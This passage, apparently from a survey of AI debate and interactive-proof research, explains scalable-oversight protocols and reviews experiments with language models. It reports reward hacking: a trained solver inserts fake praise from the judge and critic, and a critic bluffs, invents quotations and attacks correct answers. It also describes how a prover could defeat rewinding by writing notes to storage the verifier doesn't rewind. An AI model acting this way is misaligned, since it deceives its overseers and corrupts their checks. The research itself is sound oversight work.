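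The same leniency could help a dishonest Bob. If a true claim depends on all 100 sub-claims, he can say that one of them, chosen at random, is false. His probability for each sub-claim is then only 0.01 from the truth, but if he were right, the claim would certainly be false. Honest Alice therefore needs an argument whose conclusion stays reliable when each sub-claim is slightly uncertain. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most $\rho\varepsilon$ of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. The argument that needs all 100 sub-claims has $\rho=100$.

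If the argument is stable, a lying Bob eventually gets caught, either because he keeps lying until a human judgement contradicts him or because he switches to honest estimates that contradict his earlier ones. The points at stake grow by a factor of $\rho$ each round, so Alice then wins more than she lost in all the earlier rounds combined.

The theorem has two parts. An honest Alice can secure a positive score against any Bob if her argument is stable and she can answer every sub-claim in it. Against a dishonest Alice, there is always a Bob who uses moderately more computation than she does and limits her average score to about what her share of correct answers would earn. Because only the first part requires stability, fragile arguments don't help a false claim, but a true claim with only fragile arguments will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety.

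These guarantees are weaker than the original ones. They hold on average over a distribution of questions, so Alice may still win with a wrong answer to a particular question. They also describe a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Here Alice commits first, and Bob's winning strategy depends on hers.

The proof also doesn't provide a way to train Bob. It shows that a fairly small Bob exists, but training would have to find him. The proof constructs him by starting with arbitrary estimates and correcting them wherever Alice could tell them from the truth, which nobody can do without already having the true answers. Bob's size also grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of sub-claims in each step. This factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims and $2^{297}$ for 99, so Bob stays fairly small only if each step has no more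 than a handful of sub-claims.

The first version of the main theorem was wrong because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities instead of the overall probability of each answer. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, repaired the proof and joined the revised paper as co-authors.

### Sampling a robust vote

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then developed a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice again breaks her claim into sub-claims and answers each one. Bob can object that the argument is too fragile, and if he is right, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks one sub-claim at random, using carefully chosen probabilities, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

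Their example is a claim in social science that the judge would accept if a majority of the published papers were correct and supported it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that two thirds of them, 66, are correct and support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers meet both conditions, so Alice is lying about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing anything about the papers, and the probability that he picks one she is lying about is at least 17/66, or just over 1/4.

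Now suppose Alice says 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. A single lie is enough to reverse this vote. Checking one of the 50 at random might find the lie only one time in 50, and Bob can be certain only by checking them all. Under the new rules, he can object to the narrow margin instead. Li and colleagues think this restriction is natural, since nobody should put much trust in an argument that rests on many fuzzy judgements and fails if any one of them is wrong.

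The measure of fragility is fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the study of how many bits of its input an algorithm has to read. Call a set of Alice's answers critical if reversing all of them would change her conclusion. Give each answer $i$ a weight $t_i\ge 0$, so that every critical set has a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights:

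$$\rho=\min\sum_i t_i\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every critical set } B.$$

In the 66-paper vote, a critical set must contain at least 17 of the 66 papers, so a weight of 1/17 on each is enough, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. In the 50-paper vote, each supporting paper is a critical set by itself, so each needs a weight of 1 and the total is 50. If the rules allow a sensitivity of up to 4, an argument based on the first vote passes and one based on the second loses the debate. Limiting sensitivity in this way is the same as requiring stability. Bob also uses the weights to choose an answer, picking answer $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting her wrong answers would change it, so those answers form a critical set. Their total weight is therefore at least 1, and Bob picks one of them with probability at least $1/\rho$.

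Alice then has to defend a false sub-claim in the next round with another set of answers. This repeats for $d$ rounds, and a person judges the last one. If Alice lies in the first round, she therefore also lies in the last with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. The table compares this with searching everything Alice might have to defend, assuming each claim has 99 sub-claims and $\rho=4$.

| Rounds $d$ | Judgements in a full search, $99^d$ | Average number of debates to catch a lie, at most $4^d$ |
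|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 4 |
| 2 | 9,801 | 16 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 64 |
| 5 | about 9.5 billion | 1,024 |

Honest play is now a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. The guarantee also holds for each question, not just on average. An honest Alice with a robust argument never loses, and Bob's prescribed strategy works against every Alice. Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, whereas in the 2018 protocol he had to know which sub-claim was false.

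The protocol still has drawbacks. With five rounds and $\rho=4$, catching a lie with 99% probability may take about 4,700 debates, each ending in a human judgement. In training, a liar might lose only one debate in 1,024, so honesty earns more reward on average, but the difference could be hard for a learning algorithm to detect. Alice also needs to find a robust argument and know the answer to every sub-claim in it. Mathematical proofs usually aren't robust, because one wrong step can invalidate them. In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could submit machine-checkable proofs for mathematical sub-claims and debate the rest.

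### The limit for a black-box judge

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this kind can do much better. They considered a tree of sub-claims in which every step has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$ and every question at the bottom is different. Even if Bob is honest and works with the judge, and both can see the entire tree, they need at least $(1-2\varepsilon)\rho^d$ human answers between them to reach the right conclusion with probability $1-\varepsilon$. With $\rho=4$, $d=5$ rounds and a 10% error rate, that is 820 answers.

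For any way of choosing which questions to ask the human, the proof constructs a set of questions that are rarely asked but whose answers would change the conclusion if they were reversed. If two worlds differ only in those answers, Bob and the judge can't tell which one they are in unless they happen to ask one of those questions. Alice can't help them, because they have no reason to believe her.

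This result quantifies the disadvantage of treating human judgement as a black box. A theorem that holds for every oracle has to hold for one whose answer to each question reveals nothing about its answer to the next, and with such an oracle Bob and the judge must do at least $\rho^d$ work. Better debate rules won't help with fragile arguments unless the model also assumes something about the judge or the debaters.

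Real judgements are more regular than that. A reviewer who rejects one study for having 12 participants will probably reject another for having 10, and an AI debater that predicts human opinions already uses such patterns. The lower bound does not apply to protocols that can rely on these patterns. The single-prover theorem IP = PSPACE requires the judge's procedure to be written out in full, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do this for a person. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about human judgement would be enough.

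### How little the judge has to read

The lower bound counts Bob's questions together with the judge's. The judge's own share can be very small, as in doubly-efficient debate, where Bob does nearly all the checking. Debate query complexity measures this share as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the debate together, that a judge must read to decide correctly.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen et al.) shows that the problems a judge can decide by reading $O(\log n)$ bits, where $n$ is the length of the question, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with a hint of polynomial length that may depend on the question's length but not its content. One half of the proof applies the paper's bound of $\log_2 m+3$ bits for a circuit of $m$ gates to the judge's own calculation. The other half uses the fact that a judge who reads $a\log_2 n$ bits can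 look in fewer than $n^a$ different places, so a table of polynomial size can list everything the judge might do and serve as the hint.

No judge can read much less. Each bit read can send the judge to one of two places next, so $\ell$ readings can reach fewer than $2^\ell$ places overall. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must be able to reach all $n$ of them, which takes about 20 readings for a million-bit question. Letting the judge toss coins saves no more than about three readings. Proving a lower limit only six bits higher for some problem in NP would give the new circuit lower bound mentioned earlier.

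All of this assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Finding a faulty gate may take Bob far more work than reading his pointer to it takes. He can check a circuit of manageable size gate by gate, but if Alice is defending a computation that would take $2^{100}$ steps, he faces the same difficulty as the honest debater with RSA-2048. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether logarithmic reading is still enough when the debaters have limited computing power.

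### Learning to debate before an unknown judge

The protocols so far describe good play and rely on training to produce debaters who play that way. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that earlier work has largely analysed the game and neglected the training. They also question whether an AI system's advantage over people is mainly computing power. No physical machine is likely to solve the hardest instances of NP-hard problems. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve such a problem, it has probably learned something about the instances that occur in nature.

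In this model, a Proposer and a Responder face a series of questions. The Proposer answers each one, the two exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know only a set of possible ways the judge might decide, and they never see the true answers. The measure of performance is the number of wrong answers the Proposer gives over $T$ rounds.

The usual objective, winning as many rounds as possible, can fail even when every round asks the same question. Suppose the Proposer has two arguments, one conclusive and one not, and neither debater knows which is which. If the Proposer uses the conclusive argument, the judge gives the right verdict. If it uses the other, the judge adopts whatever answer the Responder names. In the worst case for the Responder, the Proposer always gives the right answer with the conclusive argument, and the Responder loses every round no matter what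 it does. Judged by worst-case losses, every strategy for the Responder is therefore equally good, including always agreeing with the Proposer. But if the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the inconclusive argument, which happens a quarter of the time, a Responder that always agrees lets it win. The Proposer then has no reason to change, so it gives the same wrong answer forever.

Lechner and colleagues fix this by counting only the losses that the Responder could have avoided, which they call regret. A Responder that minimises regret always contradicts the Proposer, and the expected number of wrong answers falls to at most 1.5, regardless of the number of rounds.

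Low regret doesn't always ensure correct answers. In another example, both debaters know that the right answer to almost every question is 0. They only have to learn the answer to one special question, which the judge reveals the first time it comes up, so debaters who cooperate to minimise mistakes make at most one. When the debaters are opposed, the Proposer must also defend the answer 0 with one of two arguments. Only one of them withstands attack, and which one varies unpredictably from question to question, so the Proposer can guarantee only that it will lose no more than half the rounds. A strategy can meet that target and still give wrong answers in half the rounds.

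The example is weaker evidence against debate than it seems. A Proposer that answered 0 every time and guessed the argument would meet the same target and almost always be right, so setting the debaters against each other allows the bad outcome but doesn't force it. The cooperative alternative also assumes that the debaters want to help the judge find the truth. Irving and colleagues set the debaters against each other because a developer can't assume this.

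The results on judging errors are more worrying, because they apply even to debaters who cooperate. Lechner and colleagues define the debate learning dimension $d$ (unrelated to the number of rounds above) as the number of mistakes that the best deterministic pair of cooperating debaters can be forced to make when the judge is always right. If the judge gives $k$ wrong verdicts, in some cases every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to $kd$, and a randomised method keeps the expected number to at most $16kd$.

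In ordinary online learning, where the learner normally sees the correct label after each guess, $k$ wrong labels add about $k$ mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly, so over a long run the learner's error rate settles at the rate of wrong labels. In debate, each wrong verdict can cause many mistakes, because the debaters never see the true answers and cannot otherwise tell that a verdict was wrong. If people misjudge a small, steady share of debates, the trained system's error rate may stay several times higher than theirs.

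## Debate tested on language models and people

The theorems about debate leave open whether training produces capable debaters, whether real judges can follow the argument, and whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers have studied these questions by running debates between language models, with people or weaker models as judges.

Experiments from 2022 to 2024 had mixed results. Most used a reading test, described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, in which the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and can quote from it, while the judge must choose between two answers without reading the story. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't significantly help human judges. In 2023, Michael and colleagues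 found a benefit when skilled people debated, but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024, Khan and colleagues got good results with language models on the reading test, but a study that Kenton led the same year found no consistent benefit when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to debate and made judges more accurate, which an earlier attempt at training had failed to do.

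### Training against a weaker judge

At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied how debate changes the model that learns from it. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one language model's judgement serves as the reward for training another. Their debates were short:

1. Alice reads a competition-style mathematics problem and writes a solution.
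2. Bob reads the solution and writes a brief critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob gets the rest. If she wins six votes, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.

One network, of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both roles and learned from both. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed and could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself. The network started slightly below that level and soon passed it. During debate training, the researchers used the true answers only to measure results. They compared debate with two other kinds of training, one in which the judge assessed Alice's solution without a critique and one in which a program rewarded her for matching the true answer.

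| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. The gain of two percentage points was small, and the larger difference came after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, but with a critic her accuracy stayed close to its peak. The judge's verdicts also stayed closely correlated with the truth for much longer. This matters because a developer would use a judge mainly on tasks where nobody has the true answers, and so couldn't tell when to stop training.

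Without a critic, Alice used crude tricks. She began adding fake comments from the judge or Bob to her solutions, and by 30% of the way through training she did this about 90% of the time. In one problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9, in order, on top of a pile during the day, and a secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. Alice argued that any of letters 1 to 7 might remain, which gives $2^7=128$ possibilities. She had assumed that letter 9 is always typed first in the afternoon. But the secretary may have typed it before lunch, or the boss may deliver it after the secretary has typed some of the others. Including those cases gives 704. The judge accepted Alice's solution, which included remarks in which "Bob" found no flaws and "the judge" praised the logic, though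 Bob took no part.

The comparison rests on only three training runs without a critic and four with one. The debate runs also had a quarter of the learning rate and used about half of each batch to train Bob instead of Alice, so slower learning may explain part of the delay in reward hacking.

The study also gives some evidence on whether self-play might go in circles. Kenton and colleagues matched each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. Both players seemed to improve at first and then settle, with no clear cycles. In another test, they instructed Alice to give wrong answers and hide the mistake. Training made her ignore the instruction, with or without a critic, and she reached about the same peak accuracy as before. They acknowledge that this is a mild test, because the bad behaviour came from a prompt and not from earlier training.

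On the four-step scale, the study reaches the step of testing on real language models. A developer ran it as an experiment on competition mathematics, not as part of training a product.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

Bob could write at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and lost reward for exceeding the limit. In preliminary runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards longer arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. If the judge nearly always sides with Bob, Alice gets almost the same reward for right and wrong answers, so she has little to learn from.

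Bob has an advantage because he goes second and can fit his attack to Alice's solution, while she has to write one that will survive any attack he chooses. The word limit reduced this advantage but didn't make him honest. He used bold type and capital letters and told the judge that solutions contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he learned to attack them anyway because he earned nothing by agreeing. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, Bob routinely made up quotations from Alice's work.

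Brown-Cohen and Kenton would tolerate some of this. A developer would keep only Alice's first answer after training, so Bob's honesty doesn't matter in itself. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. This works only if the judge still favours correct solutions over incorrect ones, and the runs without a word limit show that this can fail. But a limit of 150 words may be too short to explain a subtle mistake.

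A separate experiment suggests that the judge was more of an obstacle than the critic's lack of knowledge. The researchers stopped training Alice and trained only Bob, using the true answers. He learned reasonably well when rewarded for saying whether a solution was correct, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie depends on the judge responding to good refutations, and this judge may have been too hard to sway or too inconsistent.

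Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent project with a similar design that had more trouble with its critic. It also trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker judge evaluating the solutions, and the solutions improved. But the critic learned to call solutions wrong whether or not they were, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In the longer debates, the critic would agree with the solution at first and then call it wrong in the last turn, when nobody could reply.

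Kenton and colleagues think the choice of problems explains much of the difference. The other team's model could solve most of the problems in its easier dataset before training, and Kenton's group believes this is why the team handicapped it by limiting its hidden reasoning to 768 tokens (roughly, words or parts of words). DeepMind used harder problems and more capable models, so both players still had something to learn. This can't be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's own critic exploited the judge in the same way until the researchers limited the length of its output.

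### When a critique helps the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied only the judge and did no training. They gave a weaker model a stronger model's answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and asked it to decide whether the answer was correct. In debate, a critic could agree or disagree with the answer, while in the comparison the stronger model defended its answer unopposed. The score averages the judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge gains little by approving everything.

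| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in judge's score with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from zero. In the other three pairings, the judge approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and approved right ones about as often as before. This is useful for training because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

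Elasky and colleagues found that a critique helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairings that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objection instead of testing it. In the formal model, this check is guaranteed because the judge always evaluates the last disputed claim. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the models that benefited were also the stronger ones. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a post rewritten in June with an added set of mathematics problems, instead describes the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

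In the May study, a single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. But in the DeepMind study, when the judge was very weak, a rebuttal from Alice brought her accuracy almost back to the level she reached with the ordinary judge. The two results are compatible if rebuttals matter mainly once a critic has learned to bluff in training.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models collaborate instead of arguing for opposing answers. Two models that disagreed about an expert-level question looked for the exact point of disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. The judge was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% when each model had to defend its original answer to the end. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are generally trying to follow instructions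 and reason reliably. Under that assumption, forcing a model to keep defending an answer it would otherwise abandon is a handicap. But the experiment doesn't test the case debate is meant for, in which a developer can't rely on that assumption.

### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues collected 507 judgements, each from a different person, in five versions of an experiment. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over pairs of statements about science and technology. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government had funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. Participants chose the statement they believed, read a debate with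 three short turns per side, and chose again.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy version, where one model argued for one of the statements and answered questions, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

Asking people what they believe beforehand separates what they gained during the experiment from what they already knew, but some of that gain could come from answering twice rather than from the debate. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so if unsure participants had simply guessed again, accuracy would have tended to rise towards 50%. The consultancy group can't rule this out because it started near 50%, where guessing again would change little. A control group that answered twice without reading anything could have ruled it out, but none of the five versions included one. The sample is also smaller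 than 507 suggests. The percentages match 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, and with so few people a final score of 57.6% isn't clearly better than chance.

The highest human accuracy, 65.3%, came from combining several people's answers and giving more weight to confident ones. Carro and colleagues calculated this by regrouping answers they had already collected. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after.

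AI judges gained less than people did, and some got worse. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (which may be chance), and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models had less to gain because they already knew most of the answers. Carro and colleagues also instructed some AI judges to start from a false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 then got 13.1% of the questions right before the debate and 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 3.5% to 20.2%. Going from three AI judges to seven made no significant difference, as one would expect if the judges share the same errors.

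On this evidence, debate helps AI judges less reliably than human ones, which complicates using it to train models. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI systems to do most of the judging, because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens and people can't read that much quickly enough. DeepMind's judge did benefit from debate, but its critic had trained against that particular judge, whereas Carro and colleagues used debaters with no such training.

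### A single exchange in place of a recursion

The protocols with mathematical guarantees break a question into smaller ones until a person can check what is left. Almost none of these experiments did that. In DeepMind's main version, Alice makes one statement and Bob replies once, and the version with a rebuttal adds one more statement. The PSPACE result needs debates that get longer as the problem gets larger.

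The judge's task was also different. DeepMind's judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, rather than check one disputed step. A solution with a mistake can still end in the right answer, so even after Bob found a real flaw, the judge might have had to solve the problem itself. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

DeepMind's study adopted the theory's incentives, with opposed rewards, self-play and a judge weaker than the players. It left out three methods that later protocols use to deal with obfuscated arguments: cross-examining copies, testing for fragile arguments and assigning probabilities to sub-claims. It also gives little evidence about obfuscation, since solutions to competition problems are fairly short.

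Guan and Hou came closer to the theory in *When Debate Fails*, using reinforcement learning to train language models in the prover-estimator protocol on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They designed the rewards to match the theory's assumptions but still reported misaligned incentives. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives no method for training Bob.

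## Interactive proofs with one prover, and prover-verifier games

The critic caused much of the trouble in the debate experiments. One alternative is to remove the critic and let the judge question a single AI system. Cryptographers have studied this arrangement since the 1980s as interactive proofs.

A proof in the NP sense is a written document. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares it to a proof in a book, which the reader can check but can't question. In an interactive proof, the verifier tosses coins and asks the prover questions. The protocol must be complete, meaning an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim. It must also be sound, meaning no prover, however powerful, can convince the verifier of a false claim except with a small probability.

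In a classic example, the prover claims that two diagrams of dots joined by lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the dots would turn one into the other. Nobody knows how to write a short proof of this for every pair of diagrams, but the verifier can test the claim by secretly picking one of the two at random, shuffling its labels and asking the prover which one it was. If the diagrams differ, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same, the prover has to guess, because the shuffled copy could have come from either. A prover making a false claim therefore passes 20 rounds with probability $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million.

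Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof, as *State of the Art Report* (2023) recounts. The method checks a sum of values of the formula's polynomial. For "$x$ or $y$", the polynomial given earlier simplifies to $p(x,y)=x+y-xy$. Three of the four assignments of 0 and 1 to $x$ and $y$ satisfy the formula, so the values of $p$ at these assignments add up to 3. Suppose the prover claims that all four satisfy it, which would make the sum 4.

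1. The verifier asks for $p(x,0)+p(x,1)$ as a polynomial in $x$. The right answer is $x+1$, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. To support its claim, the prover has to send something else, say $2x+1$.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say $x=3$. The prover's polynomial gives 7 there, so the prover now has to defend the claim that $p(3,0)+p(3,1)=7$. The true sum is 4.
3. The verifier asks for $p(3,y)$ as a polynomial in $y$. The right answer is $3-2y$, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, so the prover sends $3+y$ instead.
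4. The verifier picks another random number, say $y=5$. The prover's polynomial gives 8. The verifier works out that $p(3,5)=-7$ and rejects the claim.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the prover gets away with a lie at a given step only if the verifier's random number is the point where the lines cross. Real protocols do the arithmetic modulo a large prime, so the verifier has many numbers to choose from. A formula with a hundred variables needs only a hundred such steps, although the sum has $2^{100}$ terms. A human judge couldn't carry out step 4, which is why the proof doesn't relativise.

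### Why one wrong answer can be enough

Chen and colleagues wanted a single-prover proof that still works when the computation consults an oracle. Debate works in this setting, but only if one debater is truthful. Guan, Kalai and colleagues object in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) that this assumption puts a powerful AI system on the verifier's side, whereas people need oversight most when they don't know whether they can trust any system.

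No efficient proof of this kind can cover every computation. Chen and colleagues credit this result to Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan, and explain that it holds because some computations are unstable. Suppose a computation asks a person 10,000 yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yeses is odd. Changing any one answer changes the result. If the answers follow no pattern, a verifier who checks 5,000 of them still misses a single lie half the time, so the prover saves the verifier almost no work. Guan and colleagues note that the impossibility holds even if the verifier needs protection only from provers with limited computing power.

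### Spot checks on a robust computation

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility by narrowing the class of computations. They call a computation $\varepsilon$-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers are wrong. To pass off a false output, a prover then has to lie about more than that fraction of the answers, which is often enough for random checks to be able to catch a lie.

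The prover must not know which answers the verifier will check, or it could tell the truth about those and lie about the rest. It therefore has to fix all its answers in advance. In the simplest of the protocols, it does so with a hash tree, a cryptographic tool that condenses a long list into a short fingerprint:

1. The prover runs the whole computation and records every question to the oracle with its answer.
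2. It sends the verifier the fingerprint of this list. It can later reveal any single entry and show that the entry belongs to the list, but it can't change an entry without being caught.
3. Using a standard cryptographic protocol, it proves that it knows a list with this fingerprint and that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output. This step needs no oracle, because the recorded answers stand in for it.
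4. The verifier picks $2/\varepsilon$ entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts the same questions to the oracle. It rejects the claim if any answer differs.

Suppose the computation uses 10,000 human judgements and tolerates 5% of wrong ones, so $\varepsilon=0.05$. A false output requires more than 500 wrong answers. Each random check has a chance of more than one in 20 of finding one, and 40 checks miss them all with probability at most $0.95^{40}$, or about 13%. In general,

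$$(1-\varepsilon)^{2/\varepsilon}\le e^{-2}\approx 0.135.$$

Ninety checks bring the figure below 1%. The formula doesn't depend on the total number of judgements, so 40 checks work equally well for a computation with ten million of them. But if a single wrong answer among 10,000 can change the output, $\varepsilon$ is less than 1/10,000 and the formula gives more than 20,000 checks. Sampling doesn't help in that case, because checking every answer would take fewer.

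Robustness is a special case of Li and colleagues' condition on debate, because an argument with one layer of judgements has a fractional block sensitivity of at most $1/\varepsilon$. For example, the vote of 99 papers, of which 66 support the claim, tolerates 16 wrong answers, or about 16%, and 13 checks are enough for the same level of confidence.

It is an open question how many real tasks are robust. Chen and colleagues argue that human judgement is error-prone anyway, so an output that depends on every single answer means little. They suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This makes each judgement more reliable, but the output can still depend on the majority answer to one question. Suppose 101 lawyers assess each of a contract's 10,000 clauses, and the contract passes only if every clause gets majority approval.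 If all the lawyers would reject one bad clause, a lying prover has to change only 51 of about a million answers to hide it. The verifier would need about 40,000 random checks to have a good chance of finding a changed answer, four times as many as it would take to ask one lawyer about every clause.

Honest provers may also have trouble. The model lets the prover query the oracle directly, but an AI system, like Bob in doubly-efficient debate, would more likely have to predict what people would say. If its predictions are right 99% of the time, at least one of 40 checks will fail in about a third of cases, and the verifier will reject a true claim. The verifier could allow a few mismatches, but it would then need more checks to tell an honest prover from a dishonest one.

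Chen and colleagues also give a second kind of protocol, for oracles that are low-degree polynomials. The prover commits to two polynomials, one encoding all the questions and the other all the answers. The verifier compares them at a random point, which takes one oracle query no matter how fragile the computation is. Any database can be extended to such a polynomial, but the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so the verifier needs a trusted source for that value. Chen and colleagues see the protocol as a first step towards handling oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn, which might eventually include some kinds of human judgement.

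Both kinds of protocol assume that the verifier has a description of the computation and lacks only the resources to run it. For many tasks people want to give AI systems, nobody can write such a description. Chen and colleagues list this as an open problem. As of July 2026 they had not tested the protocols, so their results are at the lowest level of the scale, "theorem only".

### Rewinding the prover

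A prover with enough computing power could find two lists with the same hash-tree fingerprint, so the guarantee covers only provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also built a version that uses checksums and is secure against any prover, but its verifier has to do much more work.

Guan and colleagues, who include two of the three researchers behind the earlier protocols, remove the fingerprint. They rely on the ability of whoever runs an AI model to save its state and restore it later. For a language model with fixed weights and no tools, the state is essentially the conversation so far, so restoring it means deleting everything added since the save.

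Rewinding a prover resembles an older idea, in which the verifier questions two provers who can't talk to each other. Its inventors compared the provers to suspects trying to cover up a crime (*On the works of Avi Wigderson*, 2023). Checking one prover's story against the other's lets the verifier verify exponentially long computations in polynomial time. A restored model is like a separate prover because it hasn't seen the other questions. Guan and colleagues prove that rewinding one prover and questioning several separate ones are equally powerful, although converting a rewinding protocol into one with two provers makes cheating easier.

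A rewindable proof works as follows:

1. The prover runs the computation and prepares a long record of it, containing the oracle's answers and the result of every step. The record is in an error-correcting code, so two different records differ in many places. The prover keeps it and doesn't send it.
2. The verifier saves the prover's state.
3. The verifier asks for one symbol of the record, restores the saved state, asks for another symbol, and so on.
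4. From these symbols and some further exchanges, the verifier checks that the record describes a valid run with the claimed output. It then recovers a random sample of the oracle's answers and compares them with the oracle.

After each restoration, the prover sees only the current question and what came before the saved state. Its replies to all the possible questions therefore form a single fixed list, as if it had written the record down and handed it over. It can't use one set of answers to pass the check on the output and another to pass the spot checks. If the prover uses random numbers, the saved state has to include them, or the replies could change between restorations.

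The verifier samples $(\ln 6)/\varepsilon$ answers, or about $1.8/\varepsilon$. A false claim can get through in three ways: the record isn't a valid run and the verifier fails to notice, the verifier recovers the wrong symbols from a valid record, or the sample contains no wrong answers. These have probabilities of at most 1/12, 1/12 and 1/6, so a false claim gets through with probability at most 1/3. Repeating the protocol makes this probability arbitrarily small, and the bounds hold even if the prover has unlimited computing power.

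| Protocol | Provers it guards against | Oracle queries | Verifier's other work grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust computation, checksums (Chen and colleagues) | Any | About $d/\varepsilon$, for $d$ layers of questions that depend on earlier answers | Size and depth of the computation |
| Robust computation, hash tree (Chen and colleagues) | Those with limited computing power | About $1/\varepsilon$ | Length of the input, and $1/\varepsilon$ |
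| Polynomial oracle (Chen and colleagues) | Those with limited computing power | 1 | Length of the input |
| Robust computation, rewinding (Guan and colleagues) | Any that the verifier can rewind | About $1/\varepsilon$ | Length of the input and output, and $1/\varepsilon$, after one reading of the whole computation |

Soundness fails if the prover has access to storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. An AI agent that can write to a file, post on a website or send a message to another model could leave itself a note about the first question and adjust its answer to the second. The proof depends on the security of the machine that runs the model. This requirement is more concrete than requiring a truthful debater, because engineers can inspect a machine's connections, but the theorem doesn't apply if they miss one.

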